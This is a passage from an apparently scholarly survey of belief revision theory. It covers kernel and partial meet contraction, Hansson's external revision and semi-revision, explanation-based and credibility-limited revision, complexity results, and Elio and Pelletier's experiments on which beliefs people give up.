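The holiday case shows how core-retainment and relevance differ. The kernels for ¬a are {d, d→o} and {d, d→p}. Suppose the agent cuts d from the shop kernel and d→p from the post-office kernel, which leaves {d→o, q}. Both cuts satisfy core-retainment, because d and d→p together imply that the post office is open. But cutting d→p violates relevance. The agent has kept d→o, so she can't put d back without a contradiction, and without d she could have kept d→p.

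An agent could reach this result sensibly. Suppose that she is surest that the shop opens on working days, less sure that today is a working day, and least sure that the post office opens on working days. If she gives up the lowest-ranked member of each kernel, as in safe contraction, she cuts d and d→p. Her mistake is to judge the kernels separately, since cutting d already breaks both. Once she thinks that today may not be a working day, the closed post office is no longer evidence that her belief about its hours is wrong. This answers the objection that a belief involved in a contradiction deserves some suspicion.

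Relevance does not measure the size of a loss, however, and it permits the agent to remove d, d→o and d→p together, which is a larger loss than the one it forbids. Suppose she keeps only q. If she restored d, adding either conditional would bring back the conflict, and if she restored a conditional, adding d would. Removing all three sentences satisfies relevance because each could bring back the conflict in this way. Relevance therefore allows her to suspend judgement between two minimal repairs, but not to combine them into a third that neither supports. Hansson nevertheless considered kernel contraction the better tool for studying repeated changes.

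### Adding first and repairing afterwards

Levi's identity defines revision by x as giving up ¬x and then adding x. *Reversing the Levi identity* (Hansson 1993) calls this internal revision and studies the opposite order, external revision, in which the agent adds x and then contracts by ¬x. External revision doesn't work for belief sets, because adding a sentence that contradicts a belief set yields the set of all sentences, whatever the agent believed before. It can work for an explicit list of beliefs, because an inconsistent list still contains only particular sentences, and the agent can find the conflicts among them.

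Hansson recommended the reversed order as a plausible description of how people change their minds. Someone often believes a new claim before noticing that it contradicts something else she believes. In external revision she temporarily accepts both sides of the contradiction, while in internal revision she temporarily accepts neither. The neighbour's listener followed the external order when she added two credible premises to her list and then found it inconsistent.

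External revision never removes the new sentence x, because no kernel for ¬x contains x. If a set of sentences together with x implies ¬x, then the set without x implies "if x, then ¬x", which is equivalent to ¬x. So x is never needed to imply ¬x, and an incision function cannot select it. By the same reasoning, contracting by ¬a keeps both of the neighbour's premises if they are on the list separately.

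For a single piece of news, the two orders offer the same choices, because each remainder of the enlarged list is a remainder of the old one with x added. They can differ across different pieces of news. Suppose the neighbour says only that the shop and the post office are closed. Exactly the same parts of the agent's old list conflict with this as with his full argument. In internal revision she contracts the old list, so by uniformity she gives up the same beliefs in both cases. If she would drop the conditionals on hearing only that both places are closed, perhaps because the opening hours may have changed, she must also drop them on hearing that today is a holiday.

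Under external revision she doesn't have to do this. Only one of the enlarged lists contains the premise about the holiday, so she may drop the conditionals in one case and d in the other. This helps someone weighing an argument, because the reasons a speaker gives for a conclusion often indicate which old belief was wrong. But external revision is less flexible in another way, since it must give the same result whether or not the new sentence was already on the list, and internal revision need not.

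In *Semi-revision* (1997), Hansson went further and let the agent reject the new sentence, x. She adds x to her list and then consolidates, which means removing enough sentences to make the list consistent. Formally, she contracts by a contradiction instead of by ¬x, so the kernels are the minimal conflicts of the enlarged list, which can contain x. In the holiday case both conflicts contain h, so an incision function may cut h, in which case the agent decides that the neighbour is wrong about the date. She may also keep one of his premises and reject the other.

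Semi-revision treats old and new beliefs alike when it restores consistency, which suits a listener who found the premises credible but had not compared them with her other beliefs. However, it gives no reason to cut one sentence rather than another. If her incision function always cuts the newest sentences, she will never accept a premise that contradicts what she already believes.

### Does the wording matter?

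The main objection to working with lists is that the results depend on how the agent writes her beliefs down. Suppose one visitor's list has the single sentence "the museum and the café are open" and another's has "the museum is open" and "the café is open". Both then learn that the museum is closed. The first visitor has to delete her only sentence and no longer has a view about the café, while the second still believes that the café is open. Nebel quotes the computer scientist Marianne Winslett, who called this a "morbid sensitivity to the syntax". Dalal's method, which uses the distance between worlds, avoids this problem.

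Nebel replied that an agent's choice of sentences matters because it shows which beliefs she values for themselves, not because of the wording. Logically equivalent lists can therefore express different values. In the museum case, the single sentence might come from one sign covering both places, and if that sign is wrong about the museum, it is a poor guide to the café. Two sentences might come from separate signs, so an error in one gives little reason to doubt the other.

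He also argued that revising belief sets still requires such information, because a method needs some basis for preferring some of their remainders to others. Dalal's method takes this basis from the choice of simple sentences, and Nebel's takes it from the list.

To make the reply precise, Nebel ranked the sentences on the list by what he called epistemic relevance, and placed every merely derived sentence below them. He then proved that revising the list gives the same results as a partial meet revision of the whole belief set that prefers remainders that keep more of the highly ranked sentences. In one example, a suspect claims to have gone swimming at the beach. The investigator saw that the sun was shining, and firmly believes anyone who swims at the beach in the sun gets a tan. The suspect has no tan. If the rule about tanning ranks highest, the sunshine second and the suspect's claim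 last, the investigator keeps the first two and concludes that the suspect was lying.

Such revisions satisfy seven of the eight AGM postulates but can violate the eighth, as another of Nebel's cases shows. An agent has three equally ranked rules of thumb about strangers: parents are married, people who live alone are unmarried, and people who wear a ring are either married or dandies. She meets a man who has a child, lives alone and wears a ring. The rules about parents and about living alone now conflict, so she can keep only one of them along with the rule about rings. Keeping the rule about parents implies that he is married, and keeping the rule about living alone implies that he is a dandy, so she believes he is one or the other.

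Suppose she had also learned at the same time that he is not a dandy. This is compatible with what she concluded from the other facts, so by the AGM rule she should add it and infer that he is married. But now the rule about living alone conflicts with the rule about rings as well. One remainder keeps the rules about parents and rings. The other keeps only the rule about living alone, and it implies that he is an unmarried man who wears a ring for no known reason. The remainders disagree about whether he is married, so she has no view on it. This does not seem to be a mistake, because the AGM rule would have her keep a conclusion that rested on the rule about rings, and the extra fact gives her a reason to doubt that rule.

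Nebel's reply succeeds only if people put sentences on their lists for good reasons. If an agent infers "the shop is closed" and writes it down, it becomes a separate belief that stays on her list even after she deletes the premises. Someone who converts a document into sentences for a program makes many such choices without noticing, such as whether to split a sentence at "and" or leave it whole. The dependence on wording is useful when the list reflects the agent's sources but arbitrary when it reflects only her style.

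### Changing only what the news is about

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, keeps belief sets but limits how far a change can spread. He observes that the six basic AGM postulates let an agent respond to any contradiction by discarding everything except the new information, and proposes that a revision should leave beliefs about unrelated matters alone. For example, someone who believes only that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful, then learns that Susan is not, should still believe that Barbara is rich. If they had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the two subjects would be connected and they might have to reconsider both.

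Parikh defines this by dividing the vocabulary. A belief set splits between two groups of simple sentences if it contains exactly what follows from two sentences taken together, one using only the first group and the other only the second. He proves that every belief set has a unique finest splitting, so there is only one way to divide it as far as possible into separate subjects. His axiom P requires that if the belief set splits into two parts and the news uses only the vocabulary of one, the agent revises that part and keeps the other unchanged. He also proves that some revision operations satisfy both P and the six postulates.

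One consequence of P is that the order of two unrelated pieces of news makes no difference. This rules out discarding all beliefs whenever a contradiction arises. Suppose someone who does this believes that the shop is open and that her bicycle is green. If she hears that the shop is open and then that her bicycle is not green, she ends up believing only that her bicycle is not green. If she hears the same news in the opposite order, she ends up believing both pieces of it.

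In the holiday case, axiom P correctly requires the agent to keep q, but it also requires her to keep d. The sentences d, o, p and q generate her whole belief set, so each is a separate subject. Her two conditionals follow from o and p, so they have no separate status once the set is closed under logical consequence. The neighbour's premises are equivalent to h∧¬o∧¬p, which does not contain d, so she has to go on believing that today is an ordinary working day. Dalal's distance gave the same answer for much the same reason. An explicit list does better here because d shares a kernel with each conditional and so can be given up, while q is in no kernel and is kept.

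Parikh's remedy is to choose a suitable vocabulary. He imagines that his children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together, so that either both are home or neither is. It is then natural to treat "Vikram is home if and only if Uma is" as a simple sentence. If he believes that they are still out and then learns that Uma is home, he keeps the belief that they are together and concludes that Vikram is home too. Similarly, replacing d with the simple sentence "the shop is open exactly when today is an ordinary working day" would make the agent give up d here, just as it reversed the result of Dalal's distance. So the axiom determines how far a change may spread only after someone has decided what the basic facts are.

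In *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, Kourousias and Makinson proved that the finest splitting is unique for infinite vocabularies too. They also showed how to modify AGM operations to satisfy Parikh's criterion, which partial meet revision can violate. According to Makinson's *Propositional Relevance through Letter-Sharing*, Odinaldo Rodrigues had independently arrived at related ideas. Williams and co-authors later proved that Parikh's criterion is inconsistent, in a strong sense, with the most influential postulates for repeated revision, those of Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl.

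### How hard the computation is

Even a program with a perfect list and a clear policy may need a very long time to revise. The basic operation is a test of whether some sentences are consistent, and every known method for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Complexity theorists therefore also ask how much work would remain if a program could get the answer to each test at once. Three classes of problem matter here:

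- Θ₂ᵖ: the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input.
- Δ₂ᵖ: the number of tests grows no faster than some power of the size.
- Π₂ᵖ: a "yes" answer means that something holds for every one of a possibly exponential number of candidates, and a program that guessed a counterexample could confirm it with a few tests.

Δ₂ᵖ contains every problem in Θ₂ᵖ, and Π₂ᵖ contains every problem in Δ₂ᵖ. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. The belief revision problem is to decide whether a given sentence follows from the agent's beliefs after she accepts the news.

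*On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1992) classified the main methods of the time by computational complexity. Deciding whether a sentence follows from every remainder of a list is Π₂ᵖ-complete, a result Nebel proved independently. His proof uses a list that contains several simple sentences, the denial of each, and one further sentence. Each way of choosing between the simple sentences and their denials gives a different remainder, so deciding whether the further sentence is kept can require checking every choice. Nebel also showed that the problem remains Π₂ᵖ-complete when the list has priorities.

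*Belief revision by examples* (2014) describes how Nebel avoided extra difficulty in keeping only the sentences that appear in every remainder, even though deciding whether a single sentence does is already a hard problem. To show that a conclusion fails, a program guesses a list that may be slightly too long and, for each sentence left out, a remainder that lacks it. If the conclusion does not follow from the longer list, it cannot follow from the correct one either.

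Revision is easier to compute when change is measured by counting rather than by inclusion. Dalal's method is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, a sharper result than Nebel's, which placed it in Δ₂ᵖ. A program can find the smallest distance in few tests by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances, and one more test then settles the question. The same method works for a policy of keeping as many sentences as possible, since the program only has to find one number. *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information* (2012) shows that a program can construct the revised list under such a policy with a number of tests polynomial in the size of the input. Inclusion gives no single number to search for, so a program may have to check each remainder separately.

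The difficulty comes from taking all the remainders into account, since finding one is much easier. In Nebel's tractable alternative, the agent ranks the sentences on her list without ties and goes through them from the top, keeping each one that is consistent with the news and with what she has already kept. In the holiday case, if the order is d→o, d→p, q, d, she keeps the first three and drops d, which takes four tests. If d comes first, she keeps d, drops both conditionals and keeps q. Unlike revision with tied priorities, this method satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

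This revision takes only polynomial time if the sentences are in Horn form, because consistency can then be tested in polynomial time. Horn form covers plain facts, rules that draw one simple conclusion from some simple conditions, and prohibitions such as "not both h and o". The holiday example fits this form, because h→(¬o∧¬p) amounts to two prohibitions. The restriction does not help every method. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) shows that Dalal's revision remains Θ₂ᵖ-complete for Horn sentences even when each clause mentions at most two simple sentences. Nebel notes that even with fast consistency tests, a program revising an unranked list would still have to find the list's largest consistent parts.

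With a strict ranking, the agent has to compare only the sentences on her list, whereas entrenchment also requires her to compare everything that follows from them. Nebel (1994), in *Base Revision Operations and Schemes*, gives this as a reason to prefer rankings of the list, because a preference over all accepted sentences is unrealistic for a computer. But a strict ranking does not let the agent suspend judgement. If she cannot decide whether to give up d or the conditionals, she has to rank them anyway, and a program that breaks the tie arbitrarily will report the result just as it reports any other.

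Parikh's splitting can reduce the work for any of these methods, since the program has to revise only the part of the list that the news is about. If a list of 100 beliefs divides into ten unrelated subjects of ten beliefs each, the program has to consider at most 1,024 combinations of beliefs for news about one subject, compared with about 10³⁰ for the whole list. The saving is much smaller when an argument's premises connect several subjects, because the program then has to revise those subjects together.

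## 1999 to 2026: revising by a whole argument, and deciding whether to accept it

Hansson's semi-revision lets an agent reject a new sentence, but people who want to change someone's mind usually give reasons for their claim. Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari (2002), in *Explanations, belief revision and defeasible reasoning*, therefore extended semi-revision from one sentence to a set of premises. They held that an agent should evaluate a claim from outside before accepting it, especially if it contradicts her beliefs, and that she needs to see its support to evaluate it.

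### What counts as an explanation

Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari call such a set of premises an explanation. Resina (2021), in *Studies on Non-Prioritized Multiple Belief Revision*, restates their definition, under which a set of sentences A explains a sentence α if it meets four conditions:

- Deduction: α follows from A.
- Consistency: A is consistent.
- Minimality: α does not follow from any proper subset of A.
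- Informational content: A has at least one consequence that does not follow from α.

The first three are the usual conditions on an argument. The fourth rules out explaining that the shop is closed by repeating that it is closed. The neighbour's premises meet all four, since "today is a holiday" does not follow from the shop and the post office being closed.

Minimality applies only to whole sentences. If the neighbour had said "today is a holiday, and it is raining in Lima", his premises would still form an explanation, because the conclusion does not follow without that sentence. An agent who accepted them would also come to believe that it is raining in Lima, so she does well to split the premises at every "and" first.

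### Adding the premises and cutting through every conflict

The agent adds the premises A to her list B, finds every minimal conflict in the combined list, and uses an incision function σ to remove at least one sentence from each. If M is the set of minimal conflicts in B∪A, the result is B∘A = (B∪A) \ σ(M). As in semi-revision, she can remove both old beliefs and new premises.

Falappa and colleagues illustrate this in their 2004 version with an example in letters, which one can read as a dispute about a parcel. The agent believes s, that the parcel was sent on Monday, and s→w, that if it was sent on Monday, it arrives by Wednesday. She also has two beliefs about something else. The sender now explains to her why the parcel will be late, using three premises:

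- s: the parcel was sent on Monday (which she already believes)
- k: snow closed the sorting office on Tuesday
- (s∧k)→¬w: if both are true, the parcel does not arrive by Wednesday

The combined list has one minimal conflict, {s, k, s→w, (s∧k)→¬w}. Falappa and colleagues list four of the possible cuts.

| Sentences removed | What she then believes about the parcel |
|---|---|
| k | It was sent on Monday and arrives by Wednesday, and snow did not close the sorting office. |
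| s→w | It was sent on Monday, snow closed the sorting office, and it will be late. |
| s | Snow closed the sorting office, and the parcel was not sent on Monday. |
| s and s→w | Snow closed the sorting office. She has no view on when the parcel was sent or when it will arrive. |

Only the second cut leads her to the sender's conclusion. The first rejects one of the sender's premises and keeps the other two. The third is strange, because she ends up denying the one thing she and the sender agreed on, but the method permits it. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) distinguishes its own explanation-guided operator from this one on two points: this one allows the explanation to be rejected, and it keeps to minimal change.

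The second construction applies partial meet to the combined list. If the agent selects the largest consistent part without k and the one without s→w, she still believes that the parcel was sent on Monday but has no view on the snow or the arrival. This is a reasonable position until she can check the weather.

Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari proved representation theorems for both constructions. Here B is the agent's list, and A and C are sets of premises.

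| Postulate | Condition | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | B∘A ⊆ B∪A | both |
| Consistency | B∘A is consistent. | both |
| Reversion | If B∪A and B∪C have the same minimal conflicts, the agent removes the same sentences from each. | both |
| Core-retainment | If she removes y, some consistent part of B∪A becomes inconsistent when y is added. | kernel |
| Relevance | If she removes y, some consistent part of B∪A that includes all of B∘A becomes inconsistent when y is added. | partial meet |

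Success is missing from the table, but a weak version of it follows from the other postulates. If the premises are compatible with her list, no part of the combined list is inconsistent. By core-retainment, nothing is removed, so she accepts every premise.

A less welcome consequence of reversion is that evidence affects the revision only if someone has stated its logical connection to the disputed beliefs. Suppose the neighbour adds that he heard about the holiday on the radio. This conflicts with nothing, so the minimal conflicts stay the same and the agent has to make the same cut as before. His source can influence her only if he also supplies a premise that connects it to the date, such as "if the radio announced a holiday, today is a holiday". That premise creates further conflicts, and she can then take the source into account.

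### When the conclusion is lost

If the agent keeps all the premises, she is committed to the conclusion, but two other plausible principles about when she accepts it fail. One says that she accepts the conclusion whenever it is compatible with what she believed. Suppose she has no opinion about the shop, but believes that the commuter bus is running and that it does not run on holidays. The neighbour's conclusion contradicts neither belief, but his premise about the holiday conflicts with them, so she may reject that premise and still have no opinion about the shop.

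Under the other link, she would keep the conclusion if she already believed it. Suppose she thinks the shop is closed because its staff are on strike, and that the staff never strike on a holiday. The neighbour tells her that the shop is closed because today is a holiday. She can't decide between the strike and the holiday, so she gives up both. She then also loses the belief that the shop is closed, although both explanations imply it. Nebel's method would have saved that belief, because it keeps whatever follows from every remainder.

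### Why the premises have to be taken together

Under the Levi identity, an agent contracts her beliefs before adding new ones. If she wants to add two premises a and b, giving up ¬a and then ¬b does not guarantee consistency. *Argumentative Credibility-based Revision in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tamargo, García and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a list whose only sentence is ¬a∨¬b, "a and b are not both true". The list implies neither ¬a nor ¬b, so both contractions leave it unchanged, and adding a and b produces a contradiction.

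The same thing happens in the holiday case, because the agent's old beliefs imply that at least one of the neighbour's premises is false, but not which one. She therefore has to contract by ¬a∨¬b.

Joining the premises into one sentence from the start, as the AGM theory does, forces the agent to accept or reject them as a block. Suppose she believes that the museum is open and that the café is open, and someone tells her that both are closed. If she receives this news as two separate sentences, the combined list has four largest consistent parts, and in two of them she accepts one sentence and rejects the other. If she receives it as one conjunction, the list has only two such parts, and she accepts either all of the news or none of it.

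The difference also matters later, when one of the premises turns out to be false. In an example from Delgrande and Jin's *Parallel Belief Revision* (2012), a reliable source says that Alice and Bob both went to a party, and it then emerges that Alice stayed at home. In all the major approaches to repeated revision, someone who accepted the news as a single conjunction must then stop believing that Bob went. In their exaggerated version, a program with no other beliefs accepts a conjunction of a trillion facts, learns that the first is false, and stops believing the rest.

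They propose that an agent who revises by a set of sentences should believe all of them and be disposed to keep the rest if some prove false, unless she has reason to connect them, for instance because Alice and Bob are a couple. This requires new postulates for a belief set, but with an explicit list of beliefs it is enough to enter the premises separately, since the agent can then delete one and keep the other.

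### Keeping a retracted rule as a rule of thumb

Deleting a general rule because of one exception loses most of the rule's useful conclusions. Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari therefore kept retracted beliefs in a weaker form, and their 2004 version does this in a programming language for reasoning with tentative rules. The agent's store of beliefs has two parts. The strict part contains facts and rules she treats as certain, and must be consistent. The defeasible part contains rules of the form "if α, then normally β", which she uses only when nothing outweighs them.

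When an agent retracts the strict rule "if α, then β", two defeasible rules replace it: "if α, then normally β" and "if not β, then normally not α". In an example from Falappa and colleagues, an agent believes that all metals are solid, that nothing solid is liquid, and that iron and mercury are metals. She then receives an explanation of why mercury is liquid: it is a metal, the pressure is normal, and mercury is liquid at normal pressure. She can restore consistency by retracting the rule that all metals are solid. She then believes that metals are normally solid, so she still concludes that iron is solid.

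She does not conclude that mercury is solid. An argument in this system is a minimal set of defeasible rules that is consistent with the strict part and, together with it, yields the conclusion. The strict part now implies that mercury is liquid and therefore not solid, so no argument can use the weakened rule to show that it is solid. Other arguments may meet this definition but still be defeated by stronger arguments that attack them.

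The 2002 account also covers particular facts, turning a retracted fact α into "normally, α". This fixes a defect in the holiday case, where the agent did not regain d, the belief that today is an ordinary working day, after the neighbour admitted his mistake. If she stores "normally, today is a working day" when she gives up d, the sentence has no effect while she believes today is a holiday, because the two together would imply that the shop is both open and closed. Once she gives up the holiday belief, she can again conclude, at least tentatively, that today is a working day.

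If she had retracted her two conditionals instead, she would still believe that the shop is normally open on working days. That is close to the sensible fallback that the shop is open on working days that are not holidays.

The method weakens only beliefs that were in the agent's own strict part. If she cuts one of the neighbour's new premises, the method keeps no record of it, so a second neighbour who says the same thing gets no support from the first. As Resina points out, a real system may also run short of memory. Every belief counts as strict until something contradicts it, however weak the agent's grounds for it, so the division between strict and defeasible beliefs depends only on her history.

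### Accepting part of what someone says

In the methods above, whether the agent accepts a premise depends on which sentences she removes. Other methods treat acceptance as a separate decision. They respond to dissatisfaction with the success postulate, which, according to Fermé in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, has been criticized more than any other AGM postulate except recovery.

In 1999 Fermé and Hansson proposed selective revision, in which the agent first decides how much of the new information to accept and then revises by that part. In their example, a child says that a dinosaur has broken grandmother's vase. A parent will believe that the vase is broken without believing in the dinosaur. A transformation function f turns the new information α into something the agent is willing to accept, and the result is K*f(α), where * is ordinary revision, in which the agent always accepts the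 input.

Tamargo and colleagues apply the idea to sets of premises and set out four conditions on f:

- It returns only premises that the speaker offered.
- It returns a consistent set if the speaker's premises were consistent.
- It returns all the premises if they are compatible with the agent's list.
- It does not depend on the wording of individual premises.

These conditions ensure that she accepts premises compatible with her beliefs, that consistent premises never make her beliefs inconsistent, and that she gives up old beliefs only if the revised list contradicts her old one. They leave most of the decision open, since they allow both a function that accepts everything and one that rejects every argument that contradicts her beliefs.

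One way to fill the gap is to let the agent hold core beliefs, which no argument can remove. Resina describes a method called evaluative multiple revision, in which the agent first sorts the new sentences into plausible and implausible ones. The plausible ones must be consistent with her core beliefs, and together with those beliefs they must not imply any implausible one. She then adds the plausible sentences to her list and removes enough old beliefs that the list implies none of the implausible ones. If her core beliefs include that today is a working day and that no working day is a holiday, she has to reject the neighbour's first premise but can still accept his second. This protects her from giving up a core belief because of a clever argument, but it also prevents a good argument from correcting a mistaken one.

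### Claims that are too incredible to consider

Hansson, Fermé and two colleagues proposed a simpler test in 2001. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises by a new sentence in the ordinary way if it belongs to her set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves her beliefs unchanged. So if an argument is joined into one conjunction and one of its premises makes the whole incredible, the argument has no effect on her beliefs.

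One condition they considered is that everything that follows from a credible sentence is credible. Someone who could accept a sentence could presumably accept its consequences, but the condition also means that nobody could make an incredible claim acceptable by giving reasons for it. If an argument's conclusion is incredible, the conjunction of its premises must be incredible too, because the conclusion follows from it.

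Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, reject the condition for a closely related reason. Their example is the claim "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". A listener will probably dismiss this or wait for an explanation. If she learns that the King visited a local school today, she will be ready to believe the claim. The longer story is credible even though it implies the shorter one, which was not credible on its own.

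They model this by giving each possible world two ranks instead of one. To revise by a sentence, the agent finds the smallest upper rank among the worlds where the sentence is true, and keeps those of these worlds whose lower rank does not exceed it. A world whose upper rank is smaller than its lower rank is unstable. It can never be kept itself, and it may prevent other worlds from being kept. Suppose the story about the nephew is true in worlds of two kinds:

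| World in which the nephew had lunch with the King | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| The King visited the school | 2 | 3 |
| The King did not visit the school | 5 | 1 |

For the bare claim, the smallest upper rank is 1. Both lower ranks are greater than 1, so no world survives and the agent rejects the claim. Adding the school visit excludes the unstable world that caused the rejection, leaving only the first row. Its lower rank of 2 does not exceed its upper rank of 3, so she accepts both the claim and the visit.

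Booth and Varzinczak replace the rejected condition with a weaker one, that "x or y" is credible if both x and y are. So if the story is incredible by itself but credible together with the school visit, it must be incredible together with the statement that there was no visit. This seems right, since otherwise she would find the story credible whether or not the King came to the school, and would have no reason to wait for the explanation.

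Booth and Varzinczak also compare their approach with a 2025 proposal by Nicolas Schwind, who had objected to the same condition. On Schwind's account, if adding a detail to a credible story makes it incredible, no further detail can make it credible again. They extend one of Schwind's examples to show why this is too rigid. It is incredible that Bob had lunch with the prime minister, but it becomes credible if the prime minister visited Bob's institute. Adding that the two also had dinner together makes the story incredible again, but less so if they discussed dinner plans over lunch.

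This explains how reasons can open an agent's mind, but not where the ranks come from. In the table, an unexplained lunch with the King blocks the explained one because its upper rank is smaller. One could think of the unexplained lunch as the first version of the story that occurs to the listener, though the formal theory gives no reason why it should occur first.

### Weighing the arguments for and against each premise

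Tamargo and colleagues give a method for deciding which premises to accept, building on a 2011 version that did not consider who had said what. The agent records the source of every sentence and ranks the sources by credibility. An argument is only as credible as its least credible source. She then evaluates each new premise.

1. She collects every argument for the premise, and every argument for its denial, that she can build from her old sentences and the new ones together.
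2. An argument stands unless a counterargument that is at least as credible defeats it. The counterargument does so only if it stands itself against its own counterarguments, and so on.
3. She subtracts the number of standing arguments against the premise from the number for it. A sceptical agent accepts the premise only if the result is above zero, and a credulous one also accepts it at zero.

She then revises her list by the premises that passed, in the ordinary way.

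In their example, Anna wants to spend her holiday in Hawaii and believes she is going. The company's only client has told her there is no work to do, and her colleague Paul has told her he can replace her. She believes either of these is enough for her to go. She trusts the client most, then her boss Bob, then Paul, and herself least. Now Bob tells her that there is work to do and that Paul can't replace her if he is ill, and Paul tells her he is ill.

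| New premise | Argument for it | Argument against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is work to do. | Bob's word, defeated by the client's | The client's word, which stands | −1 |
| Paul is ill. | Paul's word, defeated | Bob's rule and Paul's offer to replace her, defeated | 0 |
| If Paul is ill, he can't replace her. | Bob's word, which stands | Paul's two statements, defeated | 1 |

The arguments about Paul's illness defeat each other because Paul is the least credible source in both. If Anna is sceptical, she accepts only Bob's rule and gives up nothing. If she is credulous, she also accepts that Paul is ill and gives up the belief that he can replace her. Either way she still believes she is going to Hawaii, because that belief is on her list and also follows from what the client said.

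However, the sceptical Anna has not suspended judgement about Paul's health. Her list still contains Paul's offer to replace her, which together with Bob's rule implies that he is not ill. Paul has just told her the opposite, and most people would believe his latest statement about his own health over his earlier offer. The example describes a change in the world, since Paul fell ill after making the offer, but the method ignores when he made each statement and gives both equal weight.

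To show that the weighing is necessary, Tamargo and colleagues compare it with a simpler test, which rejects a premise only if the agent can prove its denial using sources that are all strictly more credible than the speaker. In their test case, an agent believes b and a→¬b, both from the least credible source, and ¬c from a better one. The least credible source now asserts a and a→c. The simpler test accepts both premises, because every proof that a is false uses at least one sentence from that source. The agent must then give up ¬c, her best-supported belief, and she drops a→¬b as well.

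The full method finds two arguments against a, one from b and a→¬b, the other from ¬c and a→c. Each defeats the argument for a and so protects the other, and the result for a is −2. The agent rejects a, accepts a→c and keeps all her old beliefs. This is clearly the better outcome here, but Tamargo and colleagues base their claim that the full method outperforms the simpler one on this one constructed case, not on an experiment.

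Adding up arguments also makes the result depend on wording again. In the neighbour's case, the agent can build two arguments against "today is a holiday" from her belief that today is a working day and the neighbour's own rule about holidays. One uses the shop's opening hours and the other the post office's. Unless she trusts the neighbour more than herself, the two arguments protect each other as in the test case, the result is −2, and she rejects the claim that today is a holiday. If she had written her two conditionals as the single sentence "on working days the shop and the post office are open", there would be only one argument against the claim. That argument and the neighbour's claim would defeat each other, the result would be 0, and a credulous agent would accept that today is a holiday.

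If she does trust the neighbour more than herself, she accepts the holiday on either wording, so the ranking of sources matters a lot. In the 2012 method this ranking never changes. Tamargo and colleagues acknowledge that someone who often gives good arguments, or whose statements are confirmed by more credible people, should gain credibility, but they leave this to future work.

### Making an argument prevail without restoring consistency

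All these methods end with a consistent list. In *Dynamics of Knowledge in Delp through Argument Theory Change*, Moguillansky, Rotstein and colleagues (2011) do not require the defeasible rules in a program to be consistent, because contradictions are normal in some fields. Their main example is Argentina's 2009 broadcasting law. One article forced media companies with monopolies to sell some of their assets within a year, and critics argued that this violated the constitution's protection of private property. A model of the whole legal system has to keep most of the system's contradictions while identifying what must change for a new law to stand.

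Argument theory change adds a new argument to the program and then removes rules until that argument is undefeated. Suppose the program contains these arguments:

- New argument: today is a holiday, so the shop is closed.
- Against it: the lights are on, so the shop is open.
- Against the inference from the lights: the cleaners come on holidays and switch them on. Alternatively, the lights are on a timer.
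- Against the cleaners: they are on leave.
- Against the timer: it broke last winter. Also, the owner has removed it.

The last three objections stand, so neither the cleaners nor the timer can explain the lights, and the new argument fails. It would succeed if we deleted a rule behind the claim that the cleaners were on leave, rules behind both objections to the timer, or a rule behind the inference from the lights. Deleting the argument about the cleaners would not help, because it supports the new argument.

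The first option removes one argument and the second removes two, but the first is not necessarily the smaller change. The two objections to the timer may share a rule, so one deletion could remove both. The rule behind the cleaners' leave may also support arguments elsewhere in the program that nobody wanted to disturb. Moguillansky and colleagues therefore leave the criterion for minimal change open instead of defining it as altering the fewest lines of argument.

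Besides enlarging the change, the side effects of deleting a rule may destroy an argument that was helping the new one, or even part of the new argument itself. Moguillansky and colleagues prove that removing the new argument's direct attackers can always be done safely, because every direct attacker contains at least one rule that is not in the new argument, and deleting that rule leaves the new argument intact. Where possible, they also look for deletions whose side effects remove other arguments that had to go anyway.

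Snaith and Reed's argument revision also changes a system of arguments instead of a list of beliefs, and it measures the size of a change by its effects on that system. Here "minimal" no longer means the least removal that restores consistency. If the new argument already prevails, argument theory change removes nothing, even if the program still contains rules that support the opposite conclusion. If the new argument loses, argument theory change may have to remove a rule that is not part of any conflict with the new premises, such as the rule about the cleaners' leave.

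Argument theory change always makes the new argument win, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether to accept it. Moguillansky and colleagues expect the deleted rules to matter less than the new law. In their example, a media law should not remove articles of the constitution unless it is meant to reform the constitution. If no lesser law can be deleted instead, they conclude that the legislature has to change the new law.

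## 1997 to 2025: what people give up

All the methods for revising beliefs depend on judging which beliefs matter more. Gärdenfors expected laws to outrank single facts, and Fagin and colleagues ranked a database's rules above its entries. One can also argue that a rule only summarizes observations and should be given up when an observation contradicts it. Elio and Pelletier (1997) tested which view fits what people do in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*.

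They begin with someone who believes that a colleague stays at a certain hotel whenever she is in New York and the Rangers are playing at home. He also believes that both are true this weekend. The hotel then tells him she isn't there. If he accepts this, he can give up the rule about where she stays or one of his two beliefs about the weekend.

### Rules give way more often than facts

In the first experiment, 120 students at the University of Alberta read a rule, a fact and the conclusion that follows from them, and then learned that the conclusion was false. Half read problems made of letters and nonsense syllables. The others read reports from an alien planet, for example that Pylons live in every ruin with a force field.

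The problems used two forms of inference. In modus ponens, B follows from "if A, then B" and A, and the students then learned that B was false. In modus tollens, not-A follows from "if A, then B" and not-B, and the students then learned that A was true. Both forms present the same three conflicting sentences (the rule, A and not-B) in a different order. The students had to accept the new information and choose one of three revisions.

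| Revision | Modus ponens | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the fact, keep the rule | 20% | 25% |
| Give up the rule, become unsure of the fact | 34% | 46% |
| Give up the rule, keep the fact | 48% | 29% |

At least three-quarters of the students gave up the rule. They did so more often with stories than with symbols. In modus ponens problems, 14% kept the rule with stories, compared with 25% with symbols. But two of the three possible answers involved giving up the rule, so students who chose at random would have done so two-thirds of the time.

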